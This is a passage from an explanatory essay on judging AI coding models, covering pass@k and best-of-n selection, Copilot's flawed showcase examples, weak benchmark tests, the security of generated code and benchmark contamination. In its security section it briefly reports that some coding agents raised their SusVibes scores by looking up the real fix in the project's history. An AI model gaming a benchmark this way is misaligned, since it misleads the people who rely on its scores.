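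A model can also write its own tests and use them to choose. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, compared this with choosing by tests that come with the task. They used a compressed 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks. With one try it solved 46.3%. With 50 tries it solved 53.5% when its own tests helped to choose and 67.9% when some of the benchmark's tests did. (They graded the answers on the remaining tests.)

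To find out why the model's own tests did worse, Galanti and colleagues drew 500 candidates per task. On BigCodeBench, many correct and incorrect programs had identical results on the generated tests, so those results could not distinguish them. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of tasks had no correct program among the 500 candidates, so a better way of choosing would not have helped on those tasks. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) reports that, with ten programs and ten generated test suites from each of three recent models, accuracy also depended heavily on the rule for combining test results to pick a winner.

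Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, can't find a correct answer that is rare. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples for each problem in a set of mathematics problems and found many problems where the correct answer appeared only occasionally.

When tests let some wrong programs through, drawing more samples can't raise accuracy past a certain limit. If only 80% of the programs that pass the tests are correct, redrawing until one passes can't give more than 80% accuracy, so a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first try will stay ahead. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that this happens in practice, and that weaker models produce more of these false passes. They also scored each correct answer as 1 and gave each false pass a penalty. Even assuming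 computing was free, the best number of tries was often below ten, because the problems that need many tries are harder, and a passing program is more likely to be wrong on those problems.

### What a chosen example is worth

A presenter can usually choose well among several answers, because he or she can run each program and see whether the boulder falls. If each of $k$ answers works independently with probability $p$, the probability of having something to show is then close to $1-(1-p)^k$, which grows quickly with $k$.

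Codex solves the problem about summing odd numbers in 17% of single samples, so ten samples include at least one correct answer about 84% of the time. It solves the problem about unscrambling text in only 0.5% of samples, but a hundred samples still include a correct answer about 39% of the time. A programmer without tests would have to read about 200 attempts at the unscrambling problem, on average, to find one that worked.

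Presenters can also choose among tasks. Suppose a presenter has 20 ideas for a demonstration and allows five tries per idea, and the model succeeds on each try with probability 0.3. Each idea works at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, so the presenter ends up with about 17 successes to show, compared with about six if each idea got one try. The ideas would surely differ in difficulty, so those that drop out would mostly be the hard ones, and the remaining examples would also misrepresent the kinds of task the model can do.

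A viewer who sees one success from five tries learns almost nothing about whether the model is usually right or usually wrong. On a single try, a model that is right 90% of the time is three times as likely to succeed as one that is right 30% of the time. If both get five tries, their probabilities of succeeding at least once are nearly 1 and 0.83, so the better model is only 1.2 times as likely to produce a success.

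Chen and colleagues point out that programming involves trying an approach and fixing it, and that drawing many samples and keeping one that passes roughly imitates this. For a programmer who has good tests and can wait, pass@10 may describe the tool better than pass@1 does. Retrying is not dishonest in itself, but it can mislead a viewer who thinks a result from many tries came from one.

To infer a success rate from a demonstration, a viewer needs to know how many tasks the presenter tried, including those left out, and how many samples the presenter drew for each. A failed prompt that the presenter reworded counts as a try. The viewer also needs to know whether anyone edited the output and how the presenter chose which sample to show, since most users don't have a known answer to check against. The model version and temperature matter because both change the rate. The rate only applies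 to tasks like the ones in the demonstration, so the presenter has to say where the tasks came from.

With that information, even a small demonstration is useful. If a presenter fixes 20 tasks in advance, tries each once and reports that six worked, a standard 95% interval puts the success rate on such tasks between about 12% and 54%. The range is wide, but even its upper end is too low for a reliable tool. If the presenter showed only the six working programs and didn't mention the other 14 tasks, the success rate could be almost anything.

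### AlphaCode

AlphaCode, which the AI laboratory DeepMind built for programming contests, was the most extreme use of sampling and choosing in this period. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, drew up to a million programs for a single problem. To vary the programs, they generated half in Python and half in C++, and put randomly chosen topic labels and difficulty ratings into the prompts.

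Contest problems come with a few example inputs and outputs. AlphaCode ran every program on these and discarded those that failed, about 99% of them. Thousands could still remain, many of them minor variations of the same solution. A second model therefore wrote new test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to ten in total. Li and colleagues suggest that this order works because correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones can be wrong in many ways.

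AlphaCode was tested in simulated versions of ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field. It needed an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved.

On a separate set of contest problems, AlphaCode's largest model solved 21.0% with 1,000 samples per problem and 34.2% with a million, with ten submissions in both cases. Each tenfold increase in samples added two to six percentage points. Without the filter, extra samples added nothing. Even with filtering and grouping, AlphaCode solved far fewer problems than it would have with perfect selection, because some of the correct programs it wrote were never submitted.

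The contest result is better evidence than a selected clip. All of the training data was older than the problems, the system chose programs using only information that a contestant would have, and hidden tests decided the outcome. Li and colleagues also reported the number of samples and submissions. But they measured the whole system, including the sampling and selection. Fewer than 1% of the largest model's programs passed even the example tests, so a user who asked that model for one program would probably have received one that failed.

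By 2026 the best models no longer needed a million tries. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tested single answers on problems from Codeforces contests held after 1 July 2026, later than the models' training data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 69.8% of the problems with one answer each, while gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker open model from OpenAI, solved 21.9%. AlphaCode was tested on different problems, so the comparison with it is loose. Claude Opus 5.5 is also a reasoning model, which can discard bad attempts before it answers.

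### Comparing techniques at equal budgets

Since Codex, researchers have proposed many more elaborate ways to use extra calls to a model. The model can plan before writing code, criticise and rewrite its own code, or pass it to a second copy for review. These methods usually beat a single answer, but because they use several calls, a fair comparison would allow the same number of calls for simply drawing several answers and choosing one.

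Kadam chose among several answers for code quality, which includes readability, speed and security. The plain method, best-of-n, was to draw $n$ answers, discard those that failed the examples in the prompt, and keep the one with the lowest weighted count of warnings from static analysers, which check code for faults without running it. Kadam compared it with other techniques on four models at 4, 8 and 16 calls.

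Best-of-n uses the analysers' warnings to choose an answer, so judging it by those warnings would favour it. Kadam therefore also used four measures that play no part in the choice: the complexity of the code, a readability score from another model, and two sets of security tests. With four models, this makes 16 comparisons per technique. At four calls, best-of-n matched or beat quality instructions, planning, self-criticism, a reviewer and retrieval (adding relevant reference text to the prompt) in 13 to 16 of them, counting results too close to call as matches. The reviewer was clearly better than best-of-n in three comparisons, clearly worse in four and too close to call in nine. Quality instructions were clearly better in none and clearly worse in nine.

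Telling the model to write high-quality code reduced the number of maintainability warnings when Kadam drew four answers and kept the best. When he drew only one answer, the same instruction increased the warnings on all four models, which suggests that the apparent gains came from choosing among answers.

However, feeding the analysers' warnings back to the model for repair left far fewer warnings than best-of-n did, and so did training the model further to avoid them. The advantage was limited to warnings, and the readability judge scored the repaired code lower than best-of-n's on all four models. Several techniques also did better than best-of-n when Kadam timed the code, but mostly not when Kadam counted the instructions it executed, which is a steadier measure.

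Drawing more samples for best-of-n lowered the share of problems that both Google Gemma models in the study solved on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests. At four samples the drops were two to three percentage points, within the margin of error. They are consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' argument about imperfect choosers, since code with few warnings can still be wrong. On the new contest problems, whose answers the models could not have seen, no technique clearly raised or lowered correctness.

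Kadam then ran 66 published techniques on one of the Gemma models. Most did at least slightly better than a single answer. Only one clearly beat best-of-n on the quality it was meant to improve, and 22 were clearly worse. Chance alone would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons.

Methods that make the same number of calls can use different amounts of computation, because some calls produce much more text than others. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counted tokens instead of calls when testing reasoning on small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. No technique reliably beat repeated sampling when both used the same number of tokens. On the largest of these models, having the model rewrite its own answers scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than repeated sampling.

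## Checking whether the function is right

Pass@k counts a function as correct if it passes its unit tests. Someone watching a demonstration usually has even less evidence, just the code on the screen and perhaps one run of it. GitHub's 2021 showcase for Copilot is a good place to start because the company had good reason to pick strong examples and anyone can still read the code closely.

### Copilot's showcase

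The clearest mistake is in `isPositive`, the sentiment function. Copilot's code puts the text unchanged into a request to the web service and labels the request as form data, a format in which an ampersand separates fields. If a customer writes "Good food & terrible service", the service receives only "Good food" and presumably returns a positive verdict. The short comments above the function don't account for this error, because Copilot's own code specified form data, which requires escaping, or replacing characters such as `&` with harmless codes. The error was still on Copilot's home page, GitHub's *Your AI pair programmer*, in October 2022.

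The worst example was a shell command whose comment asked for all Python files larger than 1 KB that contain the word "copilot". The command did not run because it lacked a space before the closing `\;`. With the space added, its size threshold would be about 500 times too high, because it counted in 512-byte blocks, and it would print the matching lines instead of the file names. The comment was clear enough, so all three faults are in the code, and running the command once would have exposed the first. By October 2022 this example was no longer on the page.

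The other two examples are harder to judge. `parse_expenses` turns lines such as `2016-01-02 -34.01 USD` into a date, a value and a currency, skipping lines that start with `#`. It handles the docstring's example correctly, but it splits each line with `date, value, currency = line.split(" ")`, which needs exactly three pieces. A blank line gives one piece and a doubled space gives four, and either stops the program with an error. The failure on blank lines is partly due to the docstring, which doesn't mention them, although anyone who has worked with real expense files would expect them.

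The function also stores money as floating-point numbers. Computers store these in binary, which cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly, so in Python 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. Programmers normally use an exact decimal type for accounts. The docstring gives no type for the value, so Copilot's code does not contradict it, but the writer is unlikely to have wanted an expense parser that introduces rounding errors.

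The last example, in Go, computes the average runtime of successful runs in seconds. Impressively, Copilot's code leaves out the failed runs and divides by 1,000, because a comment elsewhere in the file gives the times in milliseconds. If no run succeeded, however, the function divides zero by zero. In Go this normally gives NaN ("not a number"), which makes any total that includes it NaN too. The fault is mainly in the comment describing the function, which leaves somebody to decide what the program should do when there are no successful runs to average. Returning 0 would avoid the NaN, but it would look as if the runs had taken no time.

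GitHub's page also includes a function with no description at all. Eight suggestions follow the signature `def max_sum_slice(xs):`, presumably meant to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Four return only the sum. The others return positions in the list, with or without the sum, and not always in the same order. Nobody can say which form is right without knowing what the rest of the program needs. (One of the eight is wrong on any reading, because its "best" sum is always the total of the whole list.)

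GitHub defended Copilot in general terms but did not defend the individual examples on the page. Copilot "doesn't test the code it suggests", so the code may not work or even make sense, and developers should test and review it like any other code. According to the page, Copilot works best with small functions, meaningful names and good docstrings. This is a fair defence of the product but a weaker one of the showcase examples, because GitHub had time to test them.

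An early tester of Copilot got code that contradicted its docstring more directly. The docstring for `tar_dir` specified a function that packs a directory into one archive file and can "optionally compress" it in one of three formats. Copilot's version picks the format from the ending of the file name and stops with an error if the ending is not `.bz2`, `.xz` or `.gz`, so it can't make an uncompressed archive. Testing it with `backup.tar` would reveal this. The function is also unnecessary, which no test would show, because Python's standard library already has `make_archive`, which does the job and supports more formats. A programmer who accepts the suggestion has to maintain the extra code.

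### Why a few tests miss so much

A second program from Copilot's first weeks shows how a bug can go unnoticed despite testing. In *Risk Assessment of GitHub Copilot*, 0xabad1dea (2021) prompted Copilot for a function that calculates the date of Easter, checked the result for a few years, and found it right each time. A reader then found a typo. The standard formula subtracts a term, $7m$, where $m$ is 1 in rare years and 0 in all others, but Copilot's code adds it. In the twentieth century, the error changes the result only in 1954 and 1981. For 1981 the function returns 2 May, although Easter fell on 19 April, and it is then right every year through 2048.

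If a bug affects a share $q$ of the possible inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

For years in the twentieth century, $q$, the share of inputs that trigger the bug, is 0.02. Eight random tests, about the HumanEval average that Chen and colleagues reported, would miss the bug 85% of the time, and it would take 149 to have a 95% chance of catching it. Good testers choose inputs that look awkward, such as the empty list, the number 1 and the last day of the month, but they would have no obvious reason to try 1981.

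Badly chosen tests are weaker still. 0xabad1dea also got a moon-phase function that always returned "New Moon", because it counted the whole days since the last midnight, which is always zero. It would have passed a test run during a new moon. Copilot could also suggest tests, and GitHub showed one for a function that recognises prime numbers. All ten numbers in that test, from 2 to 29, are prime, so Codex's faulty `is_prime` loop, which accepts 1, would pass, as would a function that returned true for everything.

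### HumanEval with eighty times the tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how many wrong answers HumanEval's tests had let through. For each problem, they showed OpenAI's ChatGPT the reference solution and some of the existing test inputs, asked for difficult new inputs, and got about 30. Their software, EvalPlus, then altered these repeatedly to make about 1,000 more. It might add 1 to a number, repeat an item in a list or remove part of a text, but it kept the data type the same.

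Some altered inputs, such as a negative length, made no sense for the problem. For 83 of the 164 problems, the team therefore wrote conditions that inputs had to meet, and the software dropped any that didn't. To grade an answer, EvalPlus ran it and the reference solution on the same inputs and compared the outputs.

The new version, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem. Liu and colleagues counted an average of 9.6 in the original, more than Chen and colleagues' 7.7, but four problems with over 100 random checks each raise that average. One of the new tests caught a mistake that is easy to miss. The function had to return the values that two lists share, in sorted order and without repeats. ChatGPT's code sorted the values correctly, but its last line turned them into a set, a Python collection with no guaranteed order. The original tests missed this because they used numbers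 such as 2, 3 and 4, which a Python set happens to list in order. Given `[6, 8, 1]` twice, the function returns `[8, 1, 6]` instead of `[1, 6, 8]`.

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models. These are some of the scores, as percentages of problems solved with one answer each:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
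| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion parameters | 32.9 | 26.8 |
| GPT-J | 12.2 | 10.4 |

With the new tests, the number of problems GPT-4 solved fell from 145 to 125, so about one in seven of its programs that the old tests accepted was wrong. With random sampling, the largest fall for any model was 19.3% of its score with one try and 28.9% with 100. The larger fall with 100 tries makes sense, since each extra try is another chance for a wrong program to pass a weak test.

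The order of the models also changed. Two open models that had been level with ChatGPT or behind it moved ahead, but by only two and six problems, so the new order is less certain than the drop in scores.

Most of the 764 tests per problem turned out to be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues cut them to about 16, and GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its 76.2% on the full set. Tests that had caught other models' wrong answers exposed more of GPT-4's errors than tests chosen just to run every branch of the reference solution, a common standard in software testing. GPT-4 scored 78.7% on the first set and 86.0%, barely below its original score, on the second, although the first had only two or three more tests per problem.

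The answer key had errors as well. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, 11% of the total. Ten had bad logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The solution to `valid_date`, which checks whether a date exists, contains this line:

```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
```

One line of a date-checking function in HumanEval is meant to reject impossible days in April, June, September and November. But Python applies `and` before `or`, so the line rejects any day above 30 in any month, including 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's tests for the problem revealed this. People wrote the function and its tests, and OpenAI published it as a correct answer, so people as well as language models can make plausible-looking errors that pass the tests.

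By October 2026, models were scoring close to the ceiling on HumanEval+. Kadam measured 96.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 with single answers and 96.1% for Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model from Google. The weaker gpt-oss-120b scored 81.3%. The benchmark can still identify a poor model, but it can't distinguish between good ones. Models may also have trained on its problems, which have been public since 2021.

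### Security

Most unit tests use inputs that an honest user would supply, but security depends on what an attacker might supply. The best-known example is SQL injection, which is similar to the ampersand mistake in `isPositive` but more dangerous. A program inserts a user's text into a database command, and a hostile user types text that the database treats as part of the command. 0xabad1dea used a two-line prompt to get code with this flaw from Copilot, and that code would work normally for a website's ordinary visitors.

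For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs, each with a gap that a careless programmer could fill insecurely, and asked Copilot for up to 25 suggestions for each. About 40% of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable. In the main group of 54 unfinished programs, the rate was 50% for C, where programmers manage memory themselves, and 38% for Python. Copilot's top suggestion was vulnerable for 24 of the 54.

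The 40% covers only scenarios in which a serious flaw was possible, so it is not the share of all Copilot's code that was insecure. On the other hand, Pearce and colleagues looked for only one type of flaw in each program. They did not check whether the program worked or whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. In one scenario, Copilot's C code reserved 32 characters for a number that, given its type, could need 48. But the number came from a random generator whose results take up at most 17 characters on an ordinary computer, so the code was bad practice rather than a vulnerability.

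More recent tests still find many insecure functions. For its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the security company Veracode had more than 150 models, many of them old, complete functions from a comment. Each task allowed both a safe and an unsafe solution, and only 55% of the results were secure. Veracode judged the code with the scanner it sells, and scanners disagree a great deal. Kadam's review of the field cites a comparison in which one scanner flagged 28% to 46% of programs and another flagged 9% to 17% of the same programs.

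Attacking the finished program gives firmer evidence. In each of BaxBench's 392 tasks, a model writes the server side of a small web application, and the graders run ordinary tests on it and then real attacks. In the benchmark's first results, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. Kadam ran BaxBench in October 2026 on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. With one attempt per task, these models wrote programs that were both correct and secure for 56% to 59% of the tasks, compared with 26% to 33% for three weaker open models. On CWEval, a set of 119 smaller tasks, the three leading models did so for 73% to 75%.

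In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced SusVibes, which tests coding agents on whole projects. They searched open-source projects for features that a programmer had first written with a security flaw and later fixed. They removed each feature, had an agent write it again from a description that did not mention security, and ran the project's tests for both function and security. The best combination of agent and model they tried, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the 186 tasks and secure working code for 11.8%.

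This result is less damning than it sounds, because the tasks were all ones on which the original programmers would have scored zero for security on their first attempts. It is more worrying that warnings did not solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of flaw to avoid, more of its code was secure, but the share that worked fell by about 7 percentage points.

People disagree about whether agents are getting better at writing secure code. *Is AI Coding Safe?*, a leaderboard that the security company Endor Labs built on SusVibes, concludes that agents are getting better at writing working code but not safe code. In its March 2026 results, the Codex agent with GPT-5.4 produced working code for 62.6% of tasks and secure code for 17.3%. Some agents had raised their scores by looking up the real fix in the project's history, so Endor Labs added a check for this.

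Kadam found that, across thirteen current models, those that solved more contest problems also wrote more secure code on BaxBench, with a correlation of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none). But on SusVibes, every leading model's pass rate was still 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests, so a program that works can still easily be unsafe.

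### Speed and maintainability

A correct function can also be too slow to use. The `is_prime` loop tries every number below `n`. For 1,000,000,007, which is prime, that means about a billion divisions. A version that stops at the square root of `n` needs only about 31,600, because any number that isn't prime has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root. Tests with small numbers won't show the difference.

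Efficiency is the one quality in Kadam's comparison that hardly improved with better models. The correlation between success on contest problems and program speed was only 0.22 when speed was measured by the number of instructions executed, and 0.15 when it was measured by running time. This may be because training on test results usually rewards any program that passes, including a slow one that stays within the time limit.

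The trend looks much better for maintainability, which means how easily other programmers can understand and change the code. The models that solved more problems wrote code that drew far fewer warnings from style-checking tools, with a correlation of −0.96. But maintainability is hard to measure. Tools can count long functions or unclear names, but they would probably not flag `tar_dir`, which is tidy but superfluous. Models can also grade readability. In one comparison that Kadam cites, their grades had a correlation with human ratings of 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Kadam's own model judge did better, with a correlation of 0.67 with three engineers' ratings.

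Small faults also accumulate. In SlopCodeBench, another test in Kadam's review, agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and the code's structure got worse in 77% of runs.

### What each way of checking costs

Adding tests is the simplest remedy. Computing time is easy to get, and EvalPlus allowed an hour of it per problem, but knowing the right outputs is harder. Liu and colleagues could compare each answer with a reference solution, but first they had to rewrite and test all 164 reference solutions. A programmer who asks a model for a new function has no such reference. The model can write the tests too, but they may share its mistakes. Tests can also be so narrow that they reject correct code.

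Property-based testing does not require a reference. The programmer states a rule that must hold for every valid input, and software tries hundreds of random inputs to find one that breaks it. For the Easter function, two such rules are that the date must be a Sunday and that it must fall between 22 March and 25 April. The faulty version breaks both rules in 1954 and 1981, when it returns a Saturday in May, so running it for every year of the century would expose the typo without anyone looking up the correct dates. Finding good rules takes thought, and weak rules miss many errors. For example, a function that always returned the first Sunday in April would satisfy both rules above.

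Code review, in which another programmer reads the code, can catch problems that no test covers. A reviewer may notice the unescaped text in `isPositive` or know that Python already has `make_archive`. Review takes skilled programmers' time, and more of it as models produce more code. It also depends on the code being readable. 0xabad1dea found the Easter function, with its single-letter variable names, "utterly inscrutable" and could judge it only by running it. The person who spotted the wrong sign was one of many readers of a public post. Few functions get that many readers, and people using an assistant may trust the result more than they should.

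A formal proof covers every input at once. The programmer writes the specification as a mathematical statement, and a proof-checking program confirms each step of an argument that the code satisfies it. For `is_prime`, the statement could be that for every whole number $n \ge 1$,

$$\texttt{is\_prime}(n) = \text{true} \iff n > 1 \text{ and no } d \text{ with } 1 < d < n \text{ divides } n$$

Codex's loop satisfies this for every number from 2 upwards but fails at 1, so no proof that it is correct could succeed. A proof for the Easter function would also fail, however rare the years it gets wrong.

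Proofs used to take far too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published in October 2026, describes a much less laborious approach. In a project with its partner Theorem, Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after finding and patching bugs. How plausible an argument looks has no effect on a proof checker, so it matters little that a language model wrote the proof.

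A proof's value depends on the statement it establishes. One of the proofs covers a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip, and shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Within those limits, this is a stronger guarantee than any number of tests could give, but it does not show that the library computes the right results or computes them quickly. To prove the results right, someone would have to write down exactly what they should be. A formal specification of `parse_expenses`, for example, would have needed a rule for blank lines, which its docstring lacked.

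## Separating general skill from memorised code

Public code contains many palindrome checkers, so OpenAI's model may have been repeating one when it wrote a palindrome checker on stage in 2020. A function can be correct, secure and fast and still show little about how the model would handle a new problem.

### What the training data may contain

The HumanEval function `incr_list` adds one to each element of a list. Codex may have trained on a file containing that exact function and reproduced it token for token. If so, the answer shows only that Codex can retrieve stored code from a description.

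Codex may instead have trained on the same problem in another form, such as a function called `add_one` that uses a five-line loop. Rewriting that solution would take some skill, but Codex would not have had to work out the method. Or perhaps no training file added one to each element of a list, but many doubled, rounded or negated each element. A correct answer would then be good evidence that Codex can write other functions that make a simple change to each element, but not that it can write functions that need a different method.

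The output is the same line of code in every case, so a viewer can't tell which of these happened. To find out, researchers have to search the training data or choose test problems that the model can't have trained on.

### GitHub's search for copied code

In 2021 GitHub looked for the most literal kind of copying, which it called recitation, in Copilot's suggestions. Nearly 300 employees had used Copilot in their daily work during an internal trial. A GitHub engineer collected the 453,780 Python suggestions they received over 396 user-weeks, where a user-week is a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python.

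Software compared each suggestion with the training data and kept those that shared a sequence of at least 60 "words" with it. Brackets, commas and other symbols counted as words, but spaces and line breaks did not. An average line of code has about ten such words, so the threshold was around six lines. Code that the user had already typed also counted, so a short suggestion could qualify by completing a longer passage from the training data. The software kept 473 suggestions, about one in a thousand.

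The engineer then sorted them by hand. Many were near-repeats, because Copilot often made almost the same suggestion again after the user typed another line. Of the 185 left after removing these, 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or code that nearly everyone writes the same way. The remaining 41 were recitations. They occurred once per ten user-weeks, with a 95% interval of 7 to 13 weeks, or in about one in 11,000 suggestions.

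All 41 recitations matched at least ten training files, and 35 matched more than a hundred. In one case, Copilot began an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had occurred more than 700,000 times in its training data. Recitations mostly came near the start of a file, where Copilot had little code to work from.

This is good evidence that Copilot did not work mainly by pasting stored passages. The engineer used judgement to label the suggestions, but even if all 185 were recitations, the rate would be only about one every two user-weeks. GitHub also published the matches so that others could relabel them.

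The study is much weaker evidence about short functions. Codex's faulty `is_prime` loop has fewer than 30 words by this count, even with its signature, so Codex could have copied the whole function and the filter would probably have missed it. The filter also can't detect paraphrase, because renaming one variable in the middle of a passage breaks the matching sequence. Presenters tend to start with a nearly empty file and a well-known task, the conditions in which Copilot recited most. The rate for employees working deep in their own projects may therefore underestimate recitation in demonstrations.

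### HumanEval problems in training data

OpenAI wrote HumanEval's problems by hand, but they aren't necessarily unique. Many programmers have written a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, and since 2021 anyone has been able to copy HumanEval's version into a public repository.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, searched several training sets for reworded versions of HumanEval problems. For each problem, they used software to find the training items closest in meaning, then had GPT-4 judge whether any were versions of the same problem. They found 31 of the 164 problems (18.9%) in a sample of the Stack, a large public collection of code, and 14 (8.5%) in a sample of RedPajama, another widely used training set. The often-repeated estimate that 8 to 18% of HumanEval overlaps with training data comes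 from these results. The samples were only 2.4 to 16 GB each, so the full sets probably contain more of the problems.

One of the matches shows how loose the idea of contamination can be. HumanEval's `sum_to_n` returns `sum(range(n + 1))`. The matching exercise is to add up all numbers between 1 and n, and its solution uses a loop. The exercise comes from CodeAlpaca, a set that an OpenAI model generated, so benchmark problems can enter training data without anyone copying them. But it would be hard to teach a model to program without such a basic exercise.

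To find out how much rephrased problems could raise a score, Yang and colleagues trained CodeLlama, an open 13-billion-parameter model, on rewritten versions of HumanEval. Its HumanEval score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, higher than the 67.0% they list for GPT-4. Training on translations into C instead raised it to 48.2%. A common filter that checks for ten matching words in a row caught none of the rewritten problems. Because they deliberately trained the model on the whole test, the results show how large the effect can get, not how large it usually is.

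Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, studied models that others had trained in the ordinary way. They searched the Stack and the Pile, another public training set, for passages resembling each HumanEval solution. Their software first counted the character changes needed to turn each passage into the solution. It then ran a plagiarism detector, which compares program structure and ignores names, on the 500 closest passages. A perfect score on either measure counted as a match. They found matches for 20 problems (12.2%) in the Pile and 31 (18.9%) in the Stack.

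StarCoderBase, an open model trained on the Stack, solved 64.5% of the problems that had a match in its training data and 22.6% of the others. Of the 50 problems it solved, 20 had a match. The version of CodeGen trained mostly on English text, from the Pile, solved 60.0% of the problems with a match and 8.3% of the others. Half of the 24 problems it solved had a match.

These gaps overstate the effect of memorisation if problems with published solutions are also easier, which seems likely because simple functions turn up more often. Riddell and colleagues could check this for MBPP, the other set of short Python problems. The Stack contained solutions to 104 MBPP problems, and the Pile lacked nearly all of those solutions. CodeGen solved only 11.5% of these 104 problems, against 19.6% of MBPP overall, so these problems were not easier. The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16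 of the 20 problems with a match in the Pile also had one in the Stack.

Code that the plagiarism detector matches to a solution may not solve the same problem. In one case the detector gave a perfect score to a function that counted values of zero or less, when the solution counted values of zero or more. Having similar solutions in the training data also doesn't help if the model can't connect them to the description. StarCoderBase failed at some problems even though similar solutions had occurred ten or more times in its training data. Given a description of the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on, it wrote a loop that added every number below n.

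Riddell and colleagues tested three models, and removing the matched problems did not change their ranking. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), however, found different rankings on contaminated and clean problems, so contamination can also affect which model looks best.

### Near-duplicates and practice

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used a much broader definition of a duplicate. They counted any training item that posed the same task as a test problem, posed a more general task, or supplied the key idea. They searched 260 GB of the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of a set of Codeforces contest problems. The best published filter they tried would have removed only 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates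 and almost none of the MBPP ones.

The 100% figure for MBPP should be read with caution. A language model judged which candidates were duplicates, and when compared with human labels, it accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. With 100 candidates for a problem, that error rate alone would nearly always produce at least one false match. A second, stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, so the result depends heavily on that model's accuracy. The first model also missed many real duplicates, and Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

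They then trained Olmo 3 further on different versions of one half of MBPP, with worked reasoning from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves and on HumanEval:

| Further training | MBPP, same half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Near-duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Exact copies helped a lot on the problems they came from and hardly at all elsewhere, as one would expect from memorised answers. Near-duplicates helped less on those problems, but they also raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

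"Shallow generalization" in the paper's title means a gain that carries over to other problems in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues found that pattern with a set of reasoning puzzles, but the HumanEval result doesn't fit it. For short Python functions, training on near-duplicates seems to have worked more like practice, which makes a HumanEval score a poor guide to how much a model memorised.

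### Testing on newer problems

A model can't have trained on a problem that nobody had written yet. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore collects problems from the contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, records each problem's date, and scores a model only on problems published after its training data ended. The 2024 version had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, with an average of 17 tests each. Fixed test sets, including SWE-bench Verified for work on whole repositories, don't have this protection.

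Comparing a model's scores on older and newer problems can also reveal contamination. A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September, when DeepSeek released it. The monthly figures are rough because LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, but a fall this large is unlikely to be chance. The model's scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level over the same period, which suggests that its training data included LeetCode solutions in particular. The score of Mistral's Codestral fell less, from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones.

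A fall in scores after the training cutoff does not by itself prove contamination. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested how well five models forecast events, using only questions whose answers emerged after training ended. Four still did clearly better on the earlier questions, even though none could have memorised an answer. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, and that knowledge becomes less useful with time. Programming methods presumably go out of date more slowly than news, but contest problems can become harder from one month to the next, which could also lower scores.

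Zhang and Stadie prove that scores from before and after the cutoff can't separate these effects on their own. One of their remedies is to test a second model that is known to be clean on the same problems:

$$\text{inflation} = \text{drop in the suspect model} - \text{drop in the clean model}$$

If a suspect model's score falls by 20 points and a clean model's falls by 5, contamination added an estimated 15 points to the suspect model's earlier score. This assumes that both scores would have fallen equally without contamination.

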